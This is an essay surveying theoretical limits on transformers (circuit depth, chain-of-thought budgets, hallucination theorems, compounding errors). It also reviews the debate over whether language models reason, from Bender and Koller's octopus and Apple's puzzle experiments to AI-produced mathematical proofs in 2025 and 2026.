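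Tracking two shuffled cups is easy. Each shuffle either swaps them or doesn't, so the final order depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd, and a shallow circuit can count them all at once. A few stages of counting are enough for three or four cups, but this method fails with five. David Barrington proved in 1989 that tracking five cups is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹, which allows the circuit's depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length.

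Logarithmic depth is enough because two shuffles in a row amount to one shuffle. A circuit can combine all the shuffles in pairs at the same time, then combine the results in pairs, and repeat until one shuffle remains. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 shuffles, and each doubling of the list adds one round. Most theorists believe no circuit of constant depth can do this. If they are right, every transformer has some length beyond which it cannot track the cups in a single pass.

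That length may be enormous. A layer can combine two shuffles with a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries, so in principle each round of combining needs only one layer. Forty layers could handle 2⁴⁰ shuffles, about a trillion, which is more than any prompt holds. In 2022 Bingbin Liu and colleagues showed that shortcuts like this exist for a wide range of tracking tasks. Models learned some of them through ordinary training, but these were unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. When a real model loses track after twenty shuffles, the cause is probably what it learned, rather than too few layers.

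In September 2026, *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) listed the belief that constant depth is not enough as its only unproved assumption. Theorists have had reason to be careful with such assumptions since October. For example, *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) proved that the time needed for accurate attention must grow with the square of the input's length if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) lists that conjecture among those refuted in October 2026, so the proof no longer establishes the limit.

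The assumption about five cups is less fragile than the refuted conjectures, since a small improvement to some algorithm would not refute it. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutations and raised it to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP.

In 2024 Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved a limit that does not depend on any unproven conjecture. It concerns chains of look-ups in which each look-up depends on the result of the one before. For any fixed number of layers, there is a fixed chain length that a model can complete only if its width grows as a power of the input's length. Width here means the number of attention heads (parts of a layer that each weigh the input separately) times the length of the model's vectors times the bits of precision. The power is small, and GPT-3, a model from 2020, already had a width of about 19 million by this measure,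 so the theorem puts no practical restriction on prompts of ordinary length.

### How many written steps are enough

A model that can write before it answers can track the cups one shuffle at a time, as a person does. It writes down the order after each shuffle, then works out the next order using only that order and the next shuffle. Tracking n shuffles takes n written steps, however few layers the model has.

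A much shorter chain of thought does not help in theory, as a short proof in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows. Suppose a model may write only log₂ n symbols, each a 0 or a 1, for an input of length n. If the input has length 1,000, that is about ten symbols, which can form only 1,024 different texts. A circuit can examine all of these in parallel, check which one the model would have written and read off the answer. This adds only two to the circuit's depth, so the problem was already in TC⁰. The method fails if the model may write 1,000 symbols, because there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ texts to examine.

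Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the known results, which the table simplifies.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
| --- | --- |
| None, or a multiple of log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| A multiple of n | Everything a Turing machine can do in n steps, but nothing that needs many more than n² |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Everything that any computer can solve |

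Early proofs of the result in the last row assumed unlimited precision or a simplified kind of attention. A 2026 proof covers softmax attention, which real models use, with a number of bits that grows only with log n. Like the universal approximation theorem, all these results concern which weights exist, not which weights training will find.

Even so, writing down steps helped models long before developers trained them to reason. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes an early experiment in which a model's accuracy at evaluating polynomials rose from 8.8% to 20.1% when it could write intermediate steps.

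Transformers can solve more problems when they can write more reasoning steps. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, November 2026) proves that for any reasonable budget of r steps, where r is at least the input length n, some problems can be solved with r^1.01 steps but not with a constant multiple of r. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that Turing machines can solve more problems given more time, but translating transformers into Turing machines loses too much efficiency for their theorem to separate r from r^1.01. Each new token draws on all the earlier ones, so t written steps become roughly t² Turing machine steps.

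Le and colleagues assumed, for the sake of contradiction, that the extra steps never help. They then padded each input with filler symbols, so that the same amount of work counted as a smaller power of the input's length. This let them extend the supposed equality to larger and larger budgets until it contradicted Hartmanis and Stearns's theorem. The proof shows that no fixed power of n is enough for every problem in P, though it doesn't identify a useful problem that needs the extra steps.

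Researchers have also looked for the minimum number of steps that particular tasks need. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) reports earlier proofs that multiplying two numbers, finding a median and deciding whether a list contains an odd number of ones all require a number of steps proportional to the length of the input. Those proofs cover transformers in which each attention head attends to exactly one position at a time. The bounds do not apply to the models in use, because softmax attention can average over many positions, which makes counting possible in one pass.

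### Sikka and Sikka's budget for each token

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, drew a much stronger conclusion from the limited work a transformer does for each token. Their argument has three steps:

1. Given a prompt of N tokens, a language model performs about N²d operations, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token.
2. Some tasks need more operations than that.
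3. The model, or any agent built on it, will therefore "unavoidably hallucinate" when it attempts such a task.

The first premise is inaccurate for the model tested in the paper, Llama-3.2-3B, which performed 109,243,372,873 operations to process a 17-token prompt. With d = 3,072, N²d is only 887,808, so the measured count was more than 120,000 times higher. Most of the operations come from multiplying each token's numbers by the model's 3.2 billion weights, and the N² term matters only for very long prompts.

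More importantly, the budget is for one token, and the model can write many, so the total work also depends on the number of tokens. Sikka and Sikka considered this reply and thought that reasoning models would not escape the limit, partly because each step still has the same low complexity. But a Turing machine reads and writes only one symbol per step, and it can compute anything that any computer can. Sikka and Sikka's formal proof cites Hartmanis and Stearns's theorem, which would equally show that a person with an hour to think must fail at some tasks.

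Their examples also have problems. They write that multiplying two n × n matrices (grids of numbers) takes n³ steps, which exceeds the model's limit when n is large. But the prompt has to contain the matrices, so N is at least 2n² and N² is at least 4n⁴, which is always more than n³. For two 100 × 100 matrices, the schoolbook method takes a million multiplications, while N² is at least 400 million. They also say that a model cannot state how many strings of k tokens can be formed from a set of n tokens, because there are so many. The answer is nᵏ, which a model can give without listing the strings.

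In another example, Sikka and Sikka say that an agent checking another agent's claim to have found the shortest route through 20 cities must compare that route with about 10¹⁷ alternatives. They exclude shortcuts such as heuristics and approximations, but an exact method from 1962 takes about n²2ⁿ steps for n cities, or 420 million for 20. An agent can write a program that uses this method and run it within seconds.

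Their remaining point against reasoning models is sound. A model can write only a limited number of tokens, and some tasks need far more. Their example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Solving it with n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so twenty discs take 1,048,575. At ten tokens a move, the solution would be about ten times as long as the million tokens that a large model of 2025 could read at once. They also accept that several models working together can do more than one can, and researchers used this approach to get past the limit a few months later.

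### Errors that multiply

Long answers face another objection even when the model has room to write them. Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in 2023 that models which write one token at a time are doomed. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, then an answer of n tokens succeeds with probability

success = (1 − e)ⁿ

| Error rate e | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
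| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.001 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The mathematics is right, but it counts against language models only if errors are independent and equally likely at every token, and if every error is fatal and never corrected.

Many errors are not fatal, since a clumsy word or a wasted step leaves the final answer unharmed. Models can also correct themselves. Suppose that a model notices and repairs 90% of its serious errors. The formula becomes

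success = (1 − 0.1e)ⁿ

and for e = 0.001 and 1,000 tokens, the chance of success rises from 37% to 90%. Reinforcement learning rewards this kind of repair whenever it leads to a correct answer. Agents that write programs also run them, and an error message can reveal a mistake the model missed.

Errors are not independent either, which can make matters worse than LeCun assumed. In 2025 Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested how long models can keep carrying out a simple plan. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then showed it a few words at a time and asked for a running total, which required no knowledge or ingenuity. Small models that were almost perfect on a single turn still failed much earlier than large ones. Accuracy at each step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when the text they were reading contained their earlier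 ones. Larger models still showed this effect, but letting models reason before answering greatly reduced it.

Sinha and colleagues also used the formula to make an optimistic point. The number of steps that a model completes half of the time is

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.69 / e

If a model's accuracy on each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, the length of task it can complete about half the time grows from 69 steps to 693, even though the gain looks negligible on a short test.

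Elliot Meyerson and colleagues showed in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) that a system can finish a very long task without a more accurate model. They chose the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, a puzzle on which Apple's researchers had reported that reasoning models collapse at much smaller sizes. Meyerson and colleagues accepted that a model which must get every step right will almost surely fail in the end. Their system did three things about it:

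1. It split the task into single moves. Each call to the model received only the current position and the instructions it needed, so it never saw earlier mistakes.
2. It asked for each move repeatedly, until one answer was ahead of every other by a set number of votes, k.
3. It discarded suspicious answers before counting the votes, such as ones that were unusually long or in the wrong format.

The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

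Voting works because its error rate shrinks exponentially with k. In the worst case, every wrong vote goes to the same wrong move. The chance that the right move wins is then

1 / (1 + (e / (1 − e))ᵏ)

With e = 0.001 and k = 3, the vote is wrong about once in a billion moves, and the chance of finishing the puzzle is 99.9%. With only one attempt at each move, that chance would be about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶.

This calculation also assumes that the votes are independent. If the model always makes the same mistake in some position, more votes won't correct it. The instructions also gave the model a rule for choosing each move, so the experiment tested execution rather than the ability to find a solution. A research project or a negotiation doesn't split into a million small questions with one right answer each. LeCun's formula is still a fair warning about long tasks in which nobody can check the steps or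 undo them, such as a series of payments, but it doesn't give a maximum length for tasks in general.

### Models that must sometimes be wrong

A language model hallucinates when it outputs something false as if it were a fact. Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli argued in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) that no model can avoid this, using the same kind of diagonal argument as the one about halting. Suppose that we number all the possible models M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, and all the possible prompts s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. We then choose the right answers, f, as follows:

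- f(s₁) is anything except what M₁ outputs for s₁.
- f(s₂) is anything except what M₁ or M₂ outputs for s₂.
- f(sᵢ) is anything except what any of the first i models outputs for sᵢ.

Each model is wrong about the prompt that shares its number and about every later prompt, so the seventh model is wrong from prompt 7 onwards. Every model is therefore wrong about infinitely many prompts, whatever its design and training. A program could compute the right answers by running the models, so the questions are answerable in principle.

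The weakness of this proof is that it defines the right answers as whatever the models do not output, and nobody needs to know those answers. People who complain about hallucinations mean errors such as invented court cases and wrong dates. *Hallucination is Inevitable* acknowledges that it doesn't account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computational abilities, which surely include most questions about such facts. The proof would also apply to any search engine or encyclopaedia that answered every query by fixed rules.

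A model that is wrong about infinitely many prompts can still be wrong very rarely. There are infinitely many prompts longer than a million words, but hardly anyone sends one. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves that with enough good training data, the probability of a hallucination can be as small as we like. Some finite list of prompts accounts for 99.9% of what people will ask, and in principle a model could learn the right answer to each of them. The necessary data could be far more than anyone can collect, but the proof shows that the diagonal argument sets no minimum error rate.

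In 2025, Michał Karpowicz published a theorem that treats a model's components as bidders in an auction, each with some private knowledge that could influence the response. He proved that no way of combining their bids can satisfy four conditions at once: the components represent their knowledge truthfully, the process neither creates nor loses information, the response reveals all the relevant knowledge, and it makes the best possible use of that knowledge. The proof does not rely on contrived questions, but applying it to language models requires the bridging premise that a transformer's parts resemble such bidders, which is open to doubt. Developers can also choose which condition to give up, for example the third, by building a model that withholds an answer when it is unsure.

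A model can also escape the diagonal argument by declining to answer. "I don't know" is never the right answer to sᵢ, but it isn't a false statement about the world. If we allow it, the theorem shows only that no model can answer every question correctly. Adam Kalai and colleagues made this point in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). A program that answers the questions in its database and outputs "I don't know" for all others never hallucinates, although it isn't very useful.

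Kalai and colleagues found a limit for base models, which have only learned to predict text. Most people's birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by memorising them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a base model whose probabilities are realistic should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Further training can teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses gets the best score.

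A penalty for mistakes would change this. Suppose that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a mistake costs three points, and guessing pays only when the model is more than 75% sure. Current models still state falsehoods with confidence, and nothing in these theorems suggests that developers will reduce the rate to zero while also keeping the models willing to answer. A model that can search the web has another option, since it can look up a birthday that it saw only once in training.

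### Going beyond the training data

People often say that a language model cannot know more than its training data. The precise version of this comes from information theory. Let X be some fact about the world, D the training data and M the finished model. If the developers built M using only D and some random numbers, then

I(X; M) ≤ I(X; D)

where I(X; D) measures, in bits, how much D reduces our uncertainty about X. Processing data cannot add information about the world that the data did not contain. If someone tossed a coin in a locked room and no text in the training data depends on the result, no method of training can produce a model that guesses it correctly more than half the time.

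This theorem is correct, but it concerns only what the data determine, not how hard it is to work out. The number 8,051 determines its factors, 83 and 97, so a reader who has the number gains no new information, in this sense, from being told the factors. Yet most people would have to work to find them, and a number with a thousand digits might be too hard for anyone to factor. Similarly, the axioms of mathematics determine everything that people can prove from them. A model that has read the axioms has all the information in every proof, but it still has to do the computation to find the proofs.

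In 2020 Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed a measure of the information that a reader with limited computing power can use. Unlike with the standard measure, processing the data can increase it. For example, decoding a secret message gives someone who has the key no new information in the standard sense, but it makes the message usable.

Some recent mathematical results show how much computation can add. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm for a problem that had been open for decades, finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. It makes no random choices, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Aaronson quotes their statement that AI "entirely generated" the main ideas. A day later OpenAI released a proof about the Fourier transform, a calculation that engineers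 use throughout signal processing. The standard method from the 1960s needs a multiple of N log N operations for N numbers. Aaronson reports that the true requirement, for circuits built from linear operations, is about N √(log N). As with the Unique Games proof, no training data contained these results.

A model can also outperform every person whose work it learned from, even without long reasoning. Suppose that each of 101 chess players finds the best move in a position 60% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The move that most of them choose is then right about 98% of the time. A model trained to predict such players learns roughly how often they choose each move, so picking its most probable move removes many individual mistakes. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer on games by players rated no higher than 1,000, roughly beginner level, and it played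 at about 1,500. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't outperform them, probably because their mistakes were less varied.

The inequality also does not apply to information that arrives after training on human text. Reinforcement learning adds the results of automatic checks, and an agent that runs a program or reads today's news receives facts that its training data could not have contained. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess using only the rules and games against itself, and it beat the strongest chess program of the time.

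A model cannot work out facts that the information it has received does not determine. No amount of reasoning will reveal the contents of an unpublished diary or the side effects of a drug that nobody has tested. This limit matters a great deal in medicine and much of science, where someone has to run experiments to get the answers, but hardly at all in mathematics, where the axioms settle most of the questions people ask.

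## Evidence and arguments that language models do not reason

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that training data made only of text do not determine what the text means. They defined meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of intentions that people use them to communicate. One pair in M consists of the words "Open the window!" and the wish to have a particular window opened. To understand an expression is to recover the intention behind it. A system trained only to predict text sees many expressions and no intentions, so Bender and Koller concluded that it cannot learn how the two are related, however much text it gets.

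### The octopus

To illustrate this, they imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding patterns and gradually learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only reply with the kind of praise that B used to send. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what "bear" and "stick" refer to.

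Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 how to fend off a bear with sticks. One answer was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store, and another was to strap the sticks to one's chest. They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" five times. Four of the completions gave a number, but none gave eight. Bender and Koller thought the addition problem was beyond GPT-2 and "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

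That prediction failed almost at once. In May 2020, six weeks before the conference where Bender and Koller presented their paper, OpenAI described GPT-3, which had also learned only to predict text. After seeing a few worked examples, its largest version correctly answered every two-digit addition problem in OpenAI's test and about 80% of the three-digit ones.

In another of their tests, a model that had read all the Java code on GitHub, but had never seen a program run, would have to predict a program's output. In another, a model that had seen text and photographs, but nothing connecting the two, would have to count the jumping dogs in a picture. Current models do well on both kinds of task. In early 2024, Alex Gu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 800 short Python functions, and it predicted 81% of the outputs correctly when it could reason first.

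These successes do not refute the argument, because the models had more to learn from than Bender and Koller assumed. Developers train them on captioned pictures and on public code, which includes tests that list a program's inputs next to the correct outputs. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner able to interpret such tests might learn what code means, which greatly reduces the argument's scope. Ordinary text is also full of explanations, worked sums and descriptions of what happened when somebody tried something. The bridging premise that the training data contain only form therefore hardly applies to the internet, although it is true of the octopus's cable.

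A model trained only on form can still learn about something outside the text if the text depends on it. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. They could read the state of nearly every square from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal in the new position.

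Bender and Koller also appealed to how children learn. Dutch children who watch German television don't pick up German from it, and toddlers learn words best when an adult is attending to the same object. These findings are good evidence about children, but using them to set a limit for machines repeats Le Conte's mistake of treating the limits of birds as limits on what engineers could build.

### Impossible languages

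Noam Chomsky and two co-authors raised a different objection in a 2023 newspaper essay, *The False Promise of ChatGPT*. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition believe people can naturally acquire only certain kinds of language. Human grammars depend on how words group into phrases, and no known language has a rule such as "put the word for *not* three words after the verb". *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (Wang and Ma, 2026) summarises the objection as the claim that language models merely predict patterns, so they cannot tell possible languages from impossible ones and have no true intelligence.

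Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small GPT-2 models on English and on versions of it altered to be impossible as human languages. The models had higher perplexity on the impossible versions, meaning they were worse at predicting the next word. In 2025 Tim Hunter found a flaw in one of the comparisons. The possible language kept a verb's ending next to the verb ("He clean s his very messy bookshelf"), while the impossible one put it four words after the verb ("He clean his very messy bookshelf s"). The models may therefore have had trouble with the distance rather than with counting the words.

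Later results are mixed. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, note that Xiulin Yang and colleagues found the same general preference across several languages, but that one impossible version of Italian was slightly easier for GPT-2 than real Italian. Wang and Ma trained GPT-2 on English with every sentence reversed, and its loss was up to 2.25 times as high as on normal English. Reversing a sentence loses no information, so this suggests a bias towards the normal order. They also trained GPT-2 on English in which the position of the negation depended on whether the sentence had an odd or even number of words. The model did clearly worse than on normal English with a small dataset, but about as well with a larger one. They trained each model only once, so some of the differences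 may be due to chance.

Leivada and colleagues tested whether a model's probabilities distinguish ungrammatical sentences from grammatical ones. They gave eight models sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water," along with versions ending in "water cold," which is ungrammatical, or "cold laptops," which is grammatical but absurd. The models consistently assigned lower probabilities to the absurd endings than to the ungrammatical ones. This shows that low probability is a poor sign of bad grammar, since a sentence can be improbable for many reasons, but it doesn't show that the models can't detect bad grammar.

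Small models therefore have some bias towards human-like languages, but it doesn't closely match linguists' distinction between possible and impossible languages. This matters for using language models to explain how children learn to speak, but it has little to do with whether the models can reason. A learner that could master impossible languages as easily as English would be no worse at English, and people can also learn unnatural systems, such as ciphers, if they work at them.

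### The Illusion of Thinking

In the best-known experiment, *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) studied reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. They distrusted the usual mathematics tests because models may have seen the answers. People had scored higher on the 2025 edition of one American competition than on the 2024 edition, but the models scored lower, perhaps because the 2024 problems were in their training data.

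They used four puzzles whose size they could vary while the rules stayed the same.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n discs to another peg, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one gap, by sliding or jumping forward | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
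| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks, moving one top block at a time | Depends on the stacks |

The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and between DeepSeek's R1, which has a reasoning step, and V3, which does not. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of each puzzle, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a simulator checked every move.

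Shojaee and colleagues found three regimes, depending on the size of the puzzle. On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models often found the right solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models were clearly ahead. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero.

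As the puzzles got harder, the reasoning models at first wrote longer chains of thought, but near the point where their accuracy collapsed they wrote shorter ones, although they had plenty of tokens left. Claude got more than 100 moves into the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi before its first mistake, but fewer than 50 into the twelve-disc one. It almost always solved the five-disc version, which takes 31 moves, yet it failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the web contains few examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles.

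Shojaee and colleagues also put a complete method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They thought executing a method should take much less computation than finding one, so they took the collapse as a sign that the models have trouble following logical steps.

Critics of language models welcomed the paper. Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, called it "pretty devastating" and thought it fitted the argument he had made since 1998 that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data but tend to fail outside it. He pointed out that Herbert Simon had solved the Tower of Hanoi with a program in 1957.

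### Output limits and unsolvable puzzles

Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus, raised several objections. The first was that a list of moves for 15 discs, at about ten tokens a move, takes some 330,000 tokens, five times the limit. Models sometimes stopped early, with a note that the full answer would be too long. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, several models nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials.

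The second, more embarrassing objection was that Shojaee and colleagues had tested River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. Those puzzles have no solution, yet the models received a score of zero for not solving them.

Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper, dropping the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs. But they pointed out that the collapse came at only seven or eight discs, and that with eight discs the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255. The output limit can't explain that. They also rejected the use of programs because standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data. This is a fair reply to Lawsen's test with 15 discs, since a model can reproduce a famous program without working anything out.

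Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their results partly supported each side. Asking for only a few Hanoi moves at a time removed the length problem, but the model still began to fail at around eight discs. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving discs back and forth endlessly. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found a similar limit of seven or eight discs for two other models.

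The results on River Crossing were very different. Gemini solved it with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It also had little trouble with a boat for two, where the models Apple tested had failed with three pairs. Larger puzzles were not always harder, since the most difficult cases had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, which very few sequences of moves solve.

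### What failing at eight discs can show

A model's failure at the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs shows that it does not reliably solve the puzzle under the instructions and settings used. To conclude that the model doesn't reason, one must also assume that anything that reasons would succeed. Marcus called this a weakness in the argument, because many people also fail at eight discs. He replied that people have the excuse of poor memory, and that a general AI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer. It is reasonable to want that from a machine, but people reason without meeting this standard.

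Iman Mirzadeh, one of the lead authors, told Marcus that they had concluded the process was "not logical and intelligent" from the models' written thoughts and from the experiment that put the method in the prompt, not from the models having limits. This is a better argument than one from limits, but a person who knows the rules of long multiplication will also make slips over hundreds of steps, and we don't usually say that those slips show an absence of logic.

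The point of collapse also moved without any change in the model's abilities. When Shojaee and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token, it collapsed at four blocks in Blocks World. With the usual random sampling, it lasted until 30 blocks.

A sudden collapse looks like evidence that a model has been matching patterns and has run out of them. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets it in this way. But small errors that build up gradually can produce the same curve. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, assume that slight inaccuracies in attention accumulate over a long task until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Accuracy then depends on the length of the task, c, and on two numbers, a noise rate r and the number of directions q in which the model can plausibly go wrong.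 When q is 2, their formula simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

With a noise rate of 0.0001, a made-up figure, this gives:

| Length of the task | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 98% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 200 | 22% |
| 400 | 6% |

Each extra disc in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so a model could go from almost always succeeding to almost always failing over three more discs while working in the same way. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks with three reasoning models and about 200,000 prompts. The formula fitted most of the results well but failed completely on one task. It also doesn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

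In November 2025, the voting system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* completed the 20-disc puzzle. Language models chose every move, but the prompt gave them a rule and only one position to consider at a time. Apple's experiment had therefore found a real weakness in long, unchecked work by a single model, but not a puzzle size that language models cannot solve.

### Mathematics in 2025 and 2026

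Mathematics is a harder test of reasoning than the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, because nobody can write down the method in advance. Models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad a month after Apple's paper came out. But Olympiad problems have known answers, and many mathematicians doubted that the result meant much for research.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how AI models began solving research problems in mathematics. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at UCLA, asked ChatGPT whether a method that Yurii Nesterov proposed in 1983 for finding the lowest point of a function always settles on an answer. ChatGPT repeatedly produced wrong proofs that contained useful steps. Ryu fed the correct parts back to it and had a proof of a simplified version after about 12 hours of work, then a proof of the full result a few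 days later. In February 2026, in a challenge called First Proof, mathematicians set ten research questions that were unlikely to be in any training data. AI models solved more than half of them within a week, some with human help.

Progress then sped up. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a general-purpose model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in a single attempt in May. In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. In *Care for a little more AI?*, Duminil-Copin (2026) wrote that the leading models were far better than he was at many mathematical tasks, although his example was their encyclopaedic knowledge, which is not the same as reasoning.

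In September 2026, Tao wrote in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that models could solve major outstanding problems in many fields. He was introducing a declaration in which 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, criticised the AI companies. Critics of the companies had no reason to exaggerate what the companies' models could do.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November came with an unusually thorough check. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it met four conditions:

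1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, a public library of formal mathematics, and experts had examined it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people had confirmed this.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the whole proof.

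Two of the checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) confirmed that all 175,187 parts of the code compile and that the main theorems depend on only three standard axioms.

A common worry about language models is that they produce text that looks like reasoning but has gaps. Computers checked the 17 million lines of this proof and found none. If reasoning means reaching a sound conclusion through steps that logically follow from one another, as Quanta Magazine's essay describes it, the proof meets that description more strictly than almost anything people have written. Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude, so it does not show what the model could have done alone. OpenAI's solution in May is better evidence of what a model can do alone.

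### Counterexamples and proofs

In August, three months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the mathematician Timothy Gowers tried to work out what the models were still bad at in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026). He called OpenAI's ten results "extraordinarily impressive" but did not think that models were better than all humans at all of mathematics. He reasoned that if they were, they would have produced far more results, given how fast they work.

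The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports that Gowers noticed nearly all of the most celebrated AI results in mathematics had disproved something. A mathematician can disprove a general claim by guessing until they find a single counterexample, but proving it requires an argument that covers every case. Gowers agreed that models could prove difficult theorems, but their strongest proofs did not match their strongest disproofs.

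Gowers thought models lacked a "nose" for which approaches were worth pursuing. When he worked with one on open problems, he would read in its output that the question had been reduced to a narrower one, which sounded promising until it had happened five times without progress. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so models have had little chance to learn when to give up on an idea. Speed also makes this skill less necessary for a model. Gowers said he would change his mind if a model produced a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which used a method he had never thought of trying. He expected models to produce such a proof eventually.

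The gap between proofs and disproofs closed within three months. OpenAI's October release included the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Mathematicians will have to judge whether either proof is as surprising as the cap-set solution, but Moshkovitz described the Unique Games construction as unlike anything in the earlier literature, which sounds close to what Gowers asked for. Gowers's observation was accurate when he made it, and he correctly warned that it would soon be out of date.

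### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Some critics accept that models give right answers but doubt that they reach them by reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) introduces an interview with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who calls AI an "alien intelligence" and wants researchers to test it as psychologists test babies and animals. Her cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse stopped tapping when the questioner unconsciously relaxed, and that it failed when the questioner didn't know the answer.

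Language models have sometimes scored well on tests of reasoning by relying on superficial cues. Bender and Koller describe how BERT, an early Google model, did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao then added copies of the questions with one part negated, so that words such as "not" no longer hinted at the answer, and BERT's score fell to chance. In 2025 Mitchell and colleagues gave newer models puzzles about patterns in coloured grids and asked them to state the rule they had used. Some models matched people's accuracy, but their rules relied on superficial features of the grids much more often than people's did.

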